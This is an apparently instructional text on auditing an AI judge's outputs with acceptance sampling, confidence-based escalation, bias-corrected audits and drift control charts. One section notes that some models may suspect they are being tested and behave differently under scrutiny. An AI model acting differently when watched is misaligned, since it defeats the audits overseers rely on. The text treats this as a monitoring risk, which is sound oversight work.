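For an AI judge, the drawback of skipping days is that the team takes longer to notice a sudden change. Suppose a team checks 125 outputs on one day in four, chosen at random. This averages 31 checks a day, compared with 50 on reduced inspection. If the error rate jumped to 4%, the team would reject a batch after an average of 5.4 days. With 50 checks every day under the military rules, it would return to normal inspection after an average of 1.7 days. Saving 19 checks a day doesn't seem worth the delay.

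### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

AI outputs often arrive one at a time, and grouping them into daily batches is somewhat arbitrary. In 1943, Dodge published a plan, CSP-1, that needs no batches. As *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains, inspectors first check every item until they find a set number, i, in a row without a defect. They then check only a fraction, f, of the items. As soon as they find a defective one, they go back to checking everything.

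The long-run share of items checked depends on the error rate, p. The plan alternates between full checking and sampling, so we can calculate this share from the average length of each phase.

During full checking, each attempt at a run of i good items succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁱ. The average number of failed attempts is therefore (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (1 − p)ⁱ. Each failure is one error, and errors make up a share p of the items, so

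items in the full-checking phase = (1 − (1 − p)ⁱ) / (p(1 − p)ⁱ)

The sampling phase ends at the first error found, which takes 1/p checks on average. Since inspectors check only a fraction f of the items, 1/(fp) items go by in that time. Dividing all the checks by all the items gives

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

With i = 100, f = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, full checking lasts 173 items on average and sampling lasts 1,000. Inspectors check 173 + 100 = 273 items out of 1,173, or 23%. If they correct every error they find, the remaining error rate is p(1 − F).

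| True error rate | Share checked | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.42% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% |

The error rate remaining after review is highest, at about 1.1%, when roughly 2% of items are bad before review. Above that 2% level, the extra checking more than offsets the extra errors.

In the running example, reviewers would check about 2,300 of the 9,704 outputs that the judge passes each day, and stop about 24 of its 100 misses. A random 24% sample would stop just as many. Dodge's plan has an advantage over simple random checking only when the error rate changes. If the rate jumps to 5% while the team is sampling, reviewers will find an error after an average of 200 outputs, or about half an hour at this volume, and return to full checking. Under a daily batch rule, they couldn't do so until the end of the day.

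The guarantee depends on reviewers noticing every error. Suppose 2% of outputs are bad but reviewers notice only half of the bad ones they check. The plan then sets the sampling rate as if the error rate were 1%, so reviewers check 23% of outputs instead of 46%. The remaining error rate is 1.8%, well above the supposed maximum.

The formula also assumes control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959) defines as a constant probability of error, with each item independent of the others. Errors in AI outputs may instead come in clusters, for example when many users ask about the same news story. In an extreme case, full checking finds no errors, and then ten arrive together as soon as sampling begins. Reviewers checking one output in every ten find one error and miss nine, and the cycle repeats every 110 outputs. The remaining error rate is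 9/110, or 8.2%. The paper studies modified plans whose limits hold without control.

Hryniewicz notes in a review that the original plan has other undesirable features, which many statisticians, including Dodge, tried to fix. For human reviewers, the most obvious problem is the uneven workload. In the running example, they would switch between reviewing a tenth of outputs and reviewing all of them about eight times a day.

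### What counts as a batch of AI outputs

The Department of Defense says a batch should, as far as practicable, contain items of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. ISO's 2026 edition is meant for one producer using one production process, so users have to apply it to each process separately. For AI outputs, this suggests keeping a separate record for each combination of task, system that produces the outputs, judge and judge's instructions.

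Combining outputs from different processes in one batch can hide a serious problem. Suppose 9,000 of the day's passed outputs come from a product where 0.5% are bad, and 704 come from another where 8% are. The overall error rate is about 1%, so a team using the plan of 125 checks would accept the combined batch about 96% of the time. If the team took all 125 checks from the smaller product, it would accept that product's outputs less than 1% of the time. But separate batches require more checks in total, because the number needed per batch depends only weakly on its size. A company with 40 small products would need 5,000 checks a day to use this plan for each.

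The military standard also requires the supplier to store each batch intact so that the buyer can still reject it. A team can hold back overnight summaries or proposed code changes in the same way. A chatbot's answers have already reached users when they are sampled, so rejecting a batch can only lead to corrections, apologies and closer checking of later outputs. The calculated limits on outgoing errors don't apply to such a product.

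### Restarting after a model update

A new version of the judge, or of the system it checks, is a new production process, and the record that justified reduced inspection comes from the old one. Read strictly, the standards require only a return to normal inspection, but there is a good case for checking every output for a period.

The argument depends on what the team believed before it took the sample. Göb and colleagues distinguish the probability of accepting a bad batch from the probability that an accepted batch is bad. The second is more useful for deciding what to release, and it depends on how common bad batches are. In the earlier example, one day in ten has a 5% error rate and the other days have 0.2%. The plan of 125 checks accepts 12.4% of the bad days and nearly all of the good ones, so only 1.4% of accepted days are bad. If an update makes a bad day as likely as a good one,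 11% of accepted days are bad, so the same clean-looking sample is much weaker evidence just after the update.

Restarting is practical if updates are infrequent. Suppose the team checks all 10,000 outputs for one day after each monthly update, then has ten days of normal inspection and nineteen of reduced inspection. It averages about 400 checks a day, or 4% of all outputs. With weekly updates, it would never reach reduced inspection and would average about 1,500 checks a day. Teams that buy a model through an online service should therefore keep the version fixed where they can, because an unannounced update would leave them relying on the old version's record.

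Unlike a factory, a software team can run a new judge on outputs that people have already labelled and compare its mistakes with the old judge's before using it. This is useful when only the judge has changed, but much less so when the system producing the outputs has changed, because a judge's error rates measured on one system can be badly wrong for another, as Li found with coding agents.

### Reviewers and incentives

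The rules depend on inspectors being available whenever checking has to increase. If each review takes two minutes, 125 checks take about four hours. A rejected batch requires 9,704 reviews, enough to occupy 40 people for a full working day. Even when the judge in the running example performs as expected, the plan rejects about one batch in 27, or roughly one a month. A company that has moved its reviewers to other jobs may find it easier to ignore the rule than to follow it. It could keep trained people on call, or hold outputs until a smaller team has checked them, but either would reduce the savings that justified the cut.

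In manufacturing, the supplier bears much of the cost of a rejected batch. Under the 1963 military standard, a rejected batch can be resubmitted only after someone has re-examined every item and removed or repaired the bad ones. ISO's scheme relies on this commercial pressure. The pressure doesn't apply to an AI judge, and the company that sells the model may never hear about the rejection. A single team that runs the judge, pays the reviewers and decides whether to reject a batch also has a reason to be lenient.

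Vandenbemden points out that "supplier" in ISO's new switching table includes internal suppliers, which pass products from one process to another. A company could likewise charge the cost of full review to the product team whose outputs failed, and block new releases until that team has fixed the cause. Someone outside the team should also decide when to move to reduced inspection. The 1963 military standard left this decision to a "responsible authority", but the 1989 edition dropped those words from the condition.

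*MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, allows a return from tightened to normal inspection only if five batches have been accepted and the supplier has corrected the cause of the errors. The second condition matters because, with the plan of 125 checks, a judge whose error rate stays at 2% still has a 5% chance of passing five tightened inspections in a row.

### Evidence from AI systems

No published study appears to have measured how these switching rules perform on AI outputs. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post from July 2026, proposes using them for AI agents' work, with a separate batch for each workflow. If a sample fails, people would review the rest of the batch and audit the workflow's recent output. The post gives no trial results and says that almost nobody in AI engineering has adopted the method. Some programmes, such as Utah's trial of AI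 prescription renewals, reduce review in planned phases, but a switching rule would also restore checking automatically.

Göb and colleagues report that routine mass inspection of finished goods has been disappearing from industry for decades, although regulators still require sampling in sectors such as medicines, medical devices and food. They criticise the traditional sampling standards because these are used to accept or reject goods without estimating their actual quality, and because they are separate from the rest of a company's quality control. An AI team could avoid the first problem by recording an error rate and a confidence interval every day, even when the rules require only a yes or no.

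A team that still checks every output can test the switching rules before relying on them. It already has human verdicts on past outputs, so it can draw the samples the rules would have required over the past few months, change the sampling according to the rules, and count the bad outputs that would have gone out. The test will be most informative if those months include at least one model update.

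## Choosing which outputs people still check

Sampling plans and switching rules set how many outputs people check, but the team also has to decide which ones. In a random audit, people check outputs chosen by chance, whatever the judge's verdict. Under escalation, they check outputs on which the judge's confidence is low or that a rule requires them to check, such as every answer about medicines.

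Escalation usually stops more bad outputs than a random audit, but a random audit gives a better estimate of how many get through. Suppose reviewers in the running example have time to check 500 of the 9,704 outputs that the judge passes each day. A random 500 would include about 5 of the 100 misses. If the judge's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, the 500 outputs with the lowest confidence might include 40. But reviewers who checked only those 500 would not know whether the other 9,204 contained 60 misses or 600.

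### Accepting only confident verdicts

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a method for deciding how confident an AI judge must be before a team accepts its verdict. The judges compare two texts, such as two summaries of the same post, and predict which one people would prefer.

The method first needs a measure of the judge's confidence. Judges overstated their confidence when asked how sure they were, and the probabilities they gave their own answers were also too high. Jung and colleagues instead use "simulated annotators", prompting the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of one human annotator's choices, and averaging the probabilities it gives each answer. The highest average is the confidence score, which is low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4 Turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between confidence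 and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. The gap was 0.113 when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement did not depend on real preferences.

The next step is to choose a threshold, using a few hundred comparisons that people have labelled. The team starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on verdicts above it. It then calculates an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate. If the limit is acceptable, the team tries a slightly lower threshold, and it stops at the first one that fails. Here are three steps from an invented example with 500 labelled comparisons, a maximum disagreement rate of 10% and 90% confidence limits:

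| Threshold | Verdicts above it | Disagreements | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 (4%) | 7.8% | Continue |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 8.8% | Continue |
| 0.85 | 300 | 24 (8%) | 10.4% | Stop and use 0.90 |

At 0.85, the observed disagreement rate is still below 10%, but the sample is too small to rule out a higher true rate. The method guarantees, with at least 90% probability over the choice of labelled sample, that the judge will agree with people on at least 90% of the verdicts the team accepts.

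"Escalate" in the paper's title means passing a low-confidence case to a stronger model. Jung and colleagues used Mistral 7B first, then GPT-3.5 Turbo, then GPT-4 Turbo. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict, and a company would send such a case to a human reviewer.

With a target of 90% agreement on summaries, the three models together accepted 56% of comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 85% on chatbot answers, they accepted 63% and met it in 91.0%. A simpler method, which chose GPT-4 Turbo's threshold from the observed disagreement rate without a confidence limit, met the two targets only 48% and 54% of the time. All three models are long out of date, and so are the shares they accepted, but the procedure works with any judge that gives a confidence score.

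The comparisons that the models left undecided were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators chose the majority answer on these, compared with 90% on those the models decided. A single reviewer's verdict on an escalated output is therefore less reliable than usual, so a team may want a second opinion.

### Limits of the guarantee

A guarantee about agreement has the same weakness as the agreement rate. The judge in the running example disagrees with careful reviewers on about 15 of every 500 outputs, which gives an upper limit of 4.2% on its disagreement rate. If the team asked for 95% agreement, that limit would fall below the 5% that this target allows, so the procedure would typically accept every verdict and escalate nothing, and all 100 daily misses would go out.

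The team could instead apply the procedure only to outputs that the judge passes, and limit the share of those that are bad. This takes many more labels. To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of the confidently passed outputs are bad, the team would need to label at least 460 passed outputs above the threshold and find no bad ones.

The guarantee also assumes that the labelled cases and future cases are independent draws from the same population. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from this by setting the thresholds on comparisons between some chatbots and applying them to comparisons between others. The models still met each target in more than 90% of runs, although at the 85% target they accepted 55% of comparisons instead of 63%. This is encouraging, but all the comparisons came from one dataset. Fiedler and Li both found that a judge's error rates can change with the system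 it is judging, so a team should retest its threshold when that system changes.

Later results have been less consistent. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the method with other open models, including GPT-OSS-120B. They set a target of 85% agreement, which the judges should have met in at least 90% of runs. The share of runs that met the target ranged from 37% to 91%, depending on the data and the models. They attribute the shortfall to the confidence scores, because agreement did not always rise with confidence. When they trained a small network to produce better scores, the range rose to between 43% and 95%.

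In theory, poor confidence scores should only reduce the number of verdicts the team accepts, because the procedure stops at the first threshold that fails. Chance variation in the test data may therefore explain part of the shortfall. The results are still a good reason to keep checking some accepted verdicts at random.

Strict error limits can leave most of the work to people. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows an AI judge each pair of answers in both orders and measures how evenly its average preference is split. The method guarantees the error limit on average over possible labelled samples, which is weaker than guaranteeing it with high probability. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, it accepted 54% of comparisons on MT-Bench under a 10% error limit, but only 7% under a 5% limit.

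Most of this research concerns choices between two answers, but some is closer to a pass or fail verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the same three researchers have a judge decide whether an answer is correct. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, it flags the answer for human review. With a 20% error limit, Qwen3 14B accepted about 45% of its verdicts on trivia questions before searching. The study did not include the human review.

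An LLM judge's confidence can become a worse guide to its agreement with people when it has more options to choose from. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, asked judges to pick the best of several summaries. They compared pairs of confidence thresholds and counted how often the higher threshold gave lower agreement with people. For GPT-OSS-120B, this happened in 11% of pairs when there were 5 summaries and 30% when there were 20. Having the judge draw up a shortlist first largely solved the problem.

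### Misses that reviewers never see

The simplest escalation rule is to have people review whatever the judge fails. In the running example, they would check 296 outputs a day:

| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad output | 100 | Not checked (100 misses) |
| Good output | 196 | Not checked (9,604) |

Every bad output in the reviewers' records is one the judge caught, so the judge's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 50%. Every good output in the records is a false alarm, so the judge's specificity appears to be 0% instead of 98%. The records would be the same whether the judge missed no bad outputs or 900.

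In medicine, this is called verification bias. It arises when doctors are more likely to give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, to patients whose screening test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that the bias makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. It also cites a review that found only 46% of 112 diagnostic studies from 1978 to 1993 corrected for the bias.

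Checking a few passed outputs is not enough to measure the judge's sensitivity if the team simply adds them to the failed ones. Suppose reviewers check all 296 failed outputs and find 100 bad ones, then check a random 500 of the 9,704 passed outputs and find 5 more. The judge caught 100 of these 105 bad outputs, so its sensitivity appears to be 95%.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983, which *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies to breast cancer diagnosis. It uses the proportions found among the checked cases to estimate the numbers among the unchecked ones. An equivalent calculation uses the same weights as Gao and colleagues' method, one over each output's chance of being checked. Each failed output was certain to be checked, so it counts once. Each passed output had a 500 in 9,704 chance, so it counts 19.4 times:

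- estimated misses = 5 × 19.4 = 97
- sensitivity = 100 / (100 + 97) = 51%
- specificity = (495 × 19.4) / (495 × 19.4 + 196) = 98%

These figures are close to the true ones, but they remain uncertain even after the correction because only 5 misses were found. The 95% interval for the day's misses runs from about 32 to 225, which puts sensitivity between 31% and 76%. After ten such days, with about 52 misses found in 5,000 checks, the interval for sensitivity would narrow to between 43% and 57%.

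The correction can be badly misleading when the audit finds very few misses. If reviewers audited only 100 passed outputs, they would have a 35% chance of finding no misses, which would put the corrected sensitivity at 100%. Finding one miss would lower it to 51%, and finding two would lower it to 34%. A team should report the interval along with the corrected figure.

Mixing the audited outputs with the failed ones, without telling reviewers which are which, may also help them notice misses. People tend to overlook rare targets, and only about 1% of the passed outputs are bad, compared with 13% of the mixed queue.

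### Keeping the weights honest

The correction works only if the team knows each output's chance of being checked. That chance can depend on anything the team has recorded, such as the judge's verdict or confidence. But among outputs with the same record, good and bad ones must be equally likely to be checked. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", and Arifin and Yusof (2022) rely on it for a related correction in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*.

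Adding outputs that users complained about to the random audit can easily break this condition. Suppose reviewers also check 20 passed outputs that drew complaints and find that 10 are bad. If the team adds these 20 to the audit, it has 15 misses in 520 checks and estimates 280 misses a day instead of about 100. The team should fix the 10 bad outputs but keep all 20 out of the random sample.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) illustrates weighting well. Two judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, assessed 3,000 answers from financial language models and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers, who could not see the judges' verdicts, labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the 2,748 agreements, so each sampled agreement counted about 11 times. The weighted agreement between DeepSeek and the researcher was 91.4%. Without weights it would have been about 77%, because half of the labelled answers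 were ones the judges disagreed on, and the researcher agreed with DeepSeek on only three in five of those.

### Checking risky groups more heavily

A stratified audit divides outputs into groups, or strata, and takes a random sample from each. The team can then check a larger share of the outputs in risky groups and still estimate the total across all groups, as in Kim's two-stage design.

Suppose 970 of the 9,704 passed outputs are about health and contain 60 of the 100 misses. The other 8,734 contain the remaining 40. The table compares five ways to allocate 500 checks. The margins of error come from the textbook formula, which is only approximate when misses are this rare.

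| Health outputs checked | Others checked | Misses found | 95% margin for the estimated 100 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to chance | Left to chance | 5 | ±84 |
| 50 | 450 | 5 | ±82 |
| 140 | 360 | 10 | ±70 |
| 300 | 200 | 19 | ±84 |
| 500 | 0 | 31 | No estimate possible |

Sampling each group in proportion to its size, as in the second row, hardly improves on a simple random sample. The method in the third row gives the most precise estimate. It follows a standard rule that makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the group's outputs that are misses. The method in the fourth row is as precise as a simple random sample but stops almost four times as many bad outputs. The method in the last row stops the most, but the team would not find out if misses outside the health group increased tenfold.

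A team would rarely know the right groups in advance, but it can get rough values of p from earlier audits. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the team samples every group at random and weights the results correctly.

A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the team samples every group at random and weights the results correctly.

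Merlo and colleagues measured how much grouping reduces the number of human labels needed when each group is sampled in proportion to its size. Three language models rated how relevant documents were to search queries, and the researchers wanted to estimate the average size of each model's errors to within 0.05. Grouping the ratings by the level the model had assigned reduced the number of labels needed by 12% to 76%. In the best case, estimating the error of Llama 3.1 8B took 246 labels instead of 1,045. Also using the model's probability for its rating raised the largest reduction to 86%, but the reductions were less consistent.

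The rating predicted errors better than the model's probability did for all three models and all three document collections. This suggests grouping outputs first by the judge's verdict and then by its confidence. The running example fits this pattern, since the judge is wrong about 66% of the outputs it fails and 1% of those it passes.

Grouping the items increased the number of labels needed to estimate kappa on the TREC Robust 2004 collection. For Mistral 7B, the estimate took 1,298 labels with simple random sampling, 1,782 with three groups and 3,025 with two. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the uneven group sizes, because one group held over 85% of the items and their formula for kappa requires a fair number from each group. A stream in which the judge passes 97% of outputs could have the same problem.

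### The same behaviour, checked or unchecked

All of these audits use checked outputs to draw conclusions about unchecked ones. This works only if the judge and the system it checks behave the same way whether or not a person will look at the result. A company can break this condition by accident, for example by running its audits through a test account that has different instructions or a longer time limit. The audit then measures behaviour in the test account, and neither a larger sample nor better weights will correct the result.

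It helps to pick the 500 outputs for review at random only after the team has stored the day's real outputs and verdicts, because the choice then cannot have affected how the system or the judge handled them. These audits also provide data for detecting drift.

Drawing the sample late does not help if a system behaves differently whenever it expects scrutiny. Some recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A team therefore cannot assume that its system behaves the same whether or not it expects scrutiny.

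## Detecting drift once fewer outputs are checked

A random audit estimates how many bad outputs currently get past the judge, but the team also has to notice when that number changes. Drift is a change over time that makes past results a poor guide, and a team that checks fewer outputs takes longer to detect it.

### Four changes and their signals

Disagreement between the judge and reviewers can rise for several reasons, and no single measurement tells them apart.

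| Change | What shows it | What can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version or instructions | Rerunning the judge on a frozen, labelled set of outputs | Statistics about the inputs |
| New mix of familiar inputs | The judge's failure rate, or counts by topic and source | The frozen set |
| New kind of bad output | A random audit of the outputs the judge passes | The frozen set and often the failure rate |
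| Shift in reviewers' standards | Reviewers blindly relabelling old outputs | Anything calculated from the judge's verdicts alone |

Suppose disagreement in the audit rises. If the judge now gives different verdicts on the frozen set, the judge has probably changed. If those verdicts are the same but reviewers now label old outputs differently, the reviewers have changed. If neither has changed, the new outputs are the likely cause.

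Most of the measured cases from 2025 and 2026 concern new judge versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, the source of the Mistral example, found that scores did not shift in a consistent direction. Scores for the same research proposals rose by about 0.3 standard deviations from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 and fell by about 0.7 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Gemma 4's average was close to Gemma 3's, but only because much lower scores for weak proposals offset higher scores for strong ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found little change between neighbouring MiniMax releases, whose accuracy on pairwise judgments differed by at most 2.2 percentage points, with no statistically significant differences.

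A judge may also change without notice. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose provider documents the identifier as a fixed snapshot. One component of the model's bias still halved during the study, while a related one did not change. The study notes that users can keep the model's weights constant but not the software that serves it.

Another reported case is less convincing. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) found a strong effect in eight runs with GPT-4o in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June, and attributed the difference to a silent update. But according to *EPC* (2026), the requests went through third-party services, and nobody had repeated the measurements on OpenAI's own interface. Those services may have changed rather than the model.

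The reports sent to curl, described earlier, are an example of outputs changing. For LLM judges, measured cases of reviewers' standards shifting are hard to find, perhaps because few teams ask reviewers to relabel old outputs.

### The p-chart

Factories have used control charts to detect this sort of change since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart developed them at Bell Laboratories. The simplest one for pass or fail data is the p-chart. Each day, the team plots the share of checked outputs on which judge and reviewer disagree. If the usual share is p and reviewers check n outputs a day, the control limits are

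p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A point outside the limits is a signal to investigate. The 3 means three standard deviations, or "three sigma", which keeps false alarms rare.

In the running example, the usual disagreement rate is about 3%. With 1,000 checks a day, the upper limit is 3% + 3 × 0.54% = 4.6%, so the chart signals when reviewers find 47 or more disagreements. With 100 checks a day, the upper limit is 3% + 3 × 1.71% = 8.1%, so the chart signals at 9 or more.

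If the disagreement rate doubles to 6%, a team making 1,000 checks a day expects 60 disagreements and has a 97% chance of finding at least the 47 needed for a signal, so the chart usually signals on the first day. With 100 checks a day, the team expects 6 disagreements, and the chance of reaching the 9 needed is only 14.6%. The average wait for a signal is then 1/0.146 = 6.8 days, during which about 68,000 outputs go through.

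If the extra 300 disagreements a day are all misses, about 2,000 additional bad outputs go out before the chart based on 100 checks signals a change, compared with about 280 for the chart based on 1,000. The judge had the same record of 97% agreement in both cases.

### The cumulative sum chart

A p-chart considers each day separately, so it ignores a run of days that are all slightly worse than usual. The statistician E. S. Page addressed this in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) with the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero:

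today's S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's disagreements − k)

The chart signals when S reaches a threshold, h. The allowance k lies between the number of disagreements expected on a normal day and the number expected after a change the team wants to detect. For usual and changed rates p₀ and p₁, the best value is

k = n × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) / ln(p₁(1 − p₀)/(p₀(1 − p₁)))

With 100 checks and a change from 3% to 6%, this gives 4.3, rounded to 4 for easier arithmetic. S tends to fall by 1 on a normal day and rise by 2 a day after the change. The method is closely related to Wald's sequential test, but it restarts from zero whenever the evidence favours the old rate.

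Suppose reviewers find 6, 3, 7, 5 and 8 disagreements on five consecutive days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that subtracts 4 from each day's count and adds the result to a running total gives 2, 1, 4, 5 and 9, so with a threshold of 8 it signals on the fifth day. A p-chart that signals at 9 disagreements in a day would not have signalled, because no day reached 9.

| Chart | Signal | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise to 6% |
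|---|---|---|---|
| p-chart, 1,000 checks a day | 47 disagreements | 480 | 1.0 |
| p-chart, 100 checks a day | 9 disagreements | 311 | 6.8 |
| CUSUM, 100 checks a day | S reaches 7 | 261 | 4.1 |
| CUSUM, 100 checks a day | S reaches 8 | 469 | 4.6 |

The false-alarm rate of the p-chart with 100 checks lies between those of the two CUSUM charts. A CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate as the p-chart would detect the drift in about 4.2 days, which is 2.6 days and about 26,000 outputs sooner. It requires no extra reviews, but detection still takes four times as long as with 1,000 checks a day.

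Both charts assume that errors are independent and that the usual rate is stable. If disagreements come in clusters, the daily rate will vary more than the formula allows, which will cause extra false alarms. In that case, the team should set the limits from the day-to-day variation it has observed.

### Setting the audit rate by the tolerable delay

Detecting a given change takes a certain amount of evidence. The CUSUM needs roughly 420 checks to detect a doubling from 3% to 6%, so halving the number of daily checks roughly doubles the delay. A team can therefore work backwards from the harm it is willing to accept:

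checks a day ≈ checks needed to detect the change / tolerable delay in days

If the change would release 300 extra bad outputs a day and the team could tolerate 1,000 in total, the team has 3.3 days to detect the change and needs about 130 checks a day. Separately, the team also needs enough checks to establish that the judge was good enough in the first place.

High past agreement doesn't remove the requirement. If a better judge disagreed with reviewers on only 0.3% of outputs, detecting a doubling to 0.6% would take about ten times as many checks as detecting one from 3% to 6%. The doubling would also do less harm, adding only 30 errors a day. But a rise from 0.3% to 6% would be as harmful as before, and very little in the judge's record would rule it out.

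The overall disagreement rate can also be the wrong thing to chart. Suppose the judge in the running example stops catching any bad outputs. Misses double from 100 to 200 a day, but disagreement only rises from 3% to 4% because most disagreements are false alarms. With 100 checks a day, a p-chart of disagreement takes an average of 56 days to signal. If reviewers instead check 100 outputs a day that the judge passed and chart only the misses, the average falls to 18 days. That may still be too long, in which case the team would need more checks each day.

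Pooling different products or topics can hide drift in the same way. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items, but separate tests for each topic often did.

### Limiting false alarms over unlimited monitoring

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm, even if nothing changes. A stricter approach limits the chance of ever raising one, however long monitoring continues. Repeating an ordinary significance test doesn't achieve this. When Li repeated one at the 5% level after every new observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. A betting method like the gambler's test described earlier raised a false alarm in 3%.

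Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build such a test for a model's error rate. They look only for harmful changes, since a model may handle an unfamiliar mix of inputs perfectly well. The team first chooses a tolerance, such as one percentage point, and an overall false-alarm probability, such as 5%. It then

- calculates an upper confidence limit for the old error rate from a labelled sample of fixed size
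- recalculates a lower confidence limit for the current error rate as new labels arrive, using an anytime-valid method
- raises an alarm if the lower limit for the current rate exceeds the upper limit for the old rate plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test works when labels arrive late, but the labels must be correct.

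The guarantee makes detection slower. Suppose a team found 30 disagreements in 1,000 checks before it cut review. The upper limit for the old rate is about 4.3%. If the true rate is now 6% and the tolerance is zero, even an ordinary lower limit, calculated only once, would typically take more than 700 new checks to rise above 4.3%. An anytime-valid limit would take more, so at 100 checks a day, the alarm would come after more than a week, later than with either chart.

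A long record of low disagreement can delay detection much further. To allow for gradual drift, one version of the test tracks the running risk, the average error rate since monitoring began. If the disagreement rate was 3% over the first 10,000 checks and then jumped to 6%, that average would take over 7,600 more checks to rise above 4.3%. At 100 checks a day, that is more than 76 days.

The standard remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas take from work by Gary Lorden in 1971, is to start a new test at every point in time and raise an alarm when any test detects drift. Tests that started recently include less old data, so they react faster. But running many tests weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time between false alarms is at least 1/δ. A team that starts one test a day and wants at most one false alarm a year on average would set δ to 1/365.

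Newer methods are designed to detect changes sooner or with fewer labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected detection delay varies inversely with the increase in the error rate, so it tends to detect the most harmful changes soonest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a test of the running risk with prediction-powered inference.

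### Monitoring without human labels

The judge gives 10,000 verdicts a day, so changes in the share of outputs it fails are easy to see. In the running example, it fails 2.96% of outputs, and the three-sigma limits for a day's verdicts are 2.45% and 3.47%. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the expected failure rate reaches the upper limit when the share of bad outputs rises from 2% to about 3.1%. Tracking the failure rate requires no human review, and the team could recalculate it every hour.

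*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the theory behind this kind of monitoring. Its example is a model that reads chest X-rays and normally finds pneumonia in 0.1% of patients, then suddenly finds it in 5%. The method assumes "label shift", meaning that the share of patients with pneumonia may change, but X-rays look the same as before within each group, those with pneumonia and those without. Under this assumption, the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

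With two labels, the method is the Rogan–Gladen correction. With more, it solves a set of equations. For a judge that rates outputs fine, minor or serious, the share of outputs it rates serious is

share rated serious = sum, over the three true levels, of (share of outputs at that level × probability that the judge rates such an output serious)

Each rating has one equation. The team gets the probabilities from old labelled data and the shares of ratings from new verdicts, so only the true shares are unknown. Lipton and colleagues proved that if the equations have a unique solution, the true shares have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's verdicts has changed. A team can therefore detect label shift by testing whether the distribution of verdicts changed from last month to this month.

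The result depends on the assumption that bad outputs still look like the old ones. As noted earlier, subtler bad outputs can lower sensitivity enough to offset a rise in their number. The offset can even be exact:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Sensitivity | Caught | False alarms | Judge fails | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100 | 196 | 296 | 100 |
| 4% | 26% | 104 | 192 | 296 | 296 |
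| 8% | 14% | 112 | 184 | 296 | 688 |

Misses increase almost sevenfold, but the judge fails 296 outputs a day in every row, so neither a chart of its failure rate nor the test for label shift would detect the change. The Rogan–Gladen estimate of the share of bad outputs would also stay at 2%. A random audit could detect the change because disagreement rises from 3.0% to 8.7%.

Any other combination that keeps the failure rate between 2.45% and 3.47% would usually look normal too. For example, a new version of a chatbot could make fewer obvious mistakes but more subtle ones.

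Statistics about the inputs, such as their length, language or topic, can show that users have started asking for something new, but not whether the judge handles it well. In an experiment by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits was tested on distorted ones. Shifting the digit's position looked least harmful to a person but reduced the network's accuracy the most. Input statistics can also stay the same while answers get worse, because users may ask the same questions of a faulty new system.

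A sudden change in any of these signals is a reason to have people check more outputs that day, but an unchanged failure rate is not a reason to have them check fewer.

### A frozen test set

A frozen set is a set of outputs that people labelled once and the team keeps unchanged. The current judge reassesses these outputs at intervals, which takes no human time. Since neither the outputs nor the labels change, a systematic change in the judge's results must come from the judge or the software around it.

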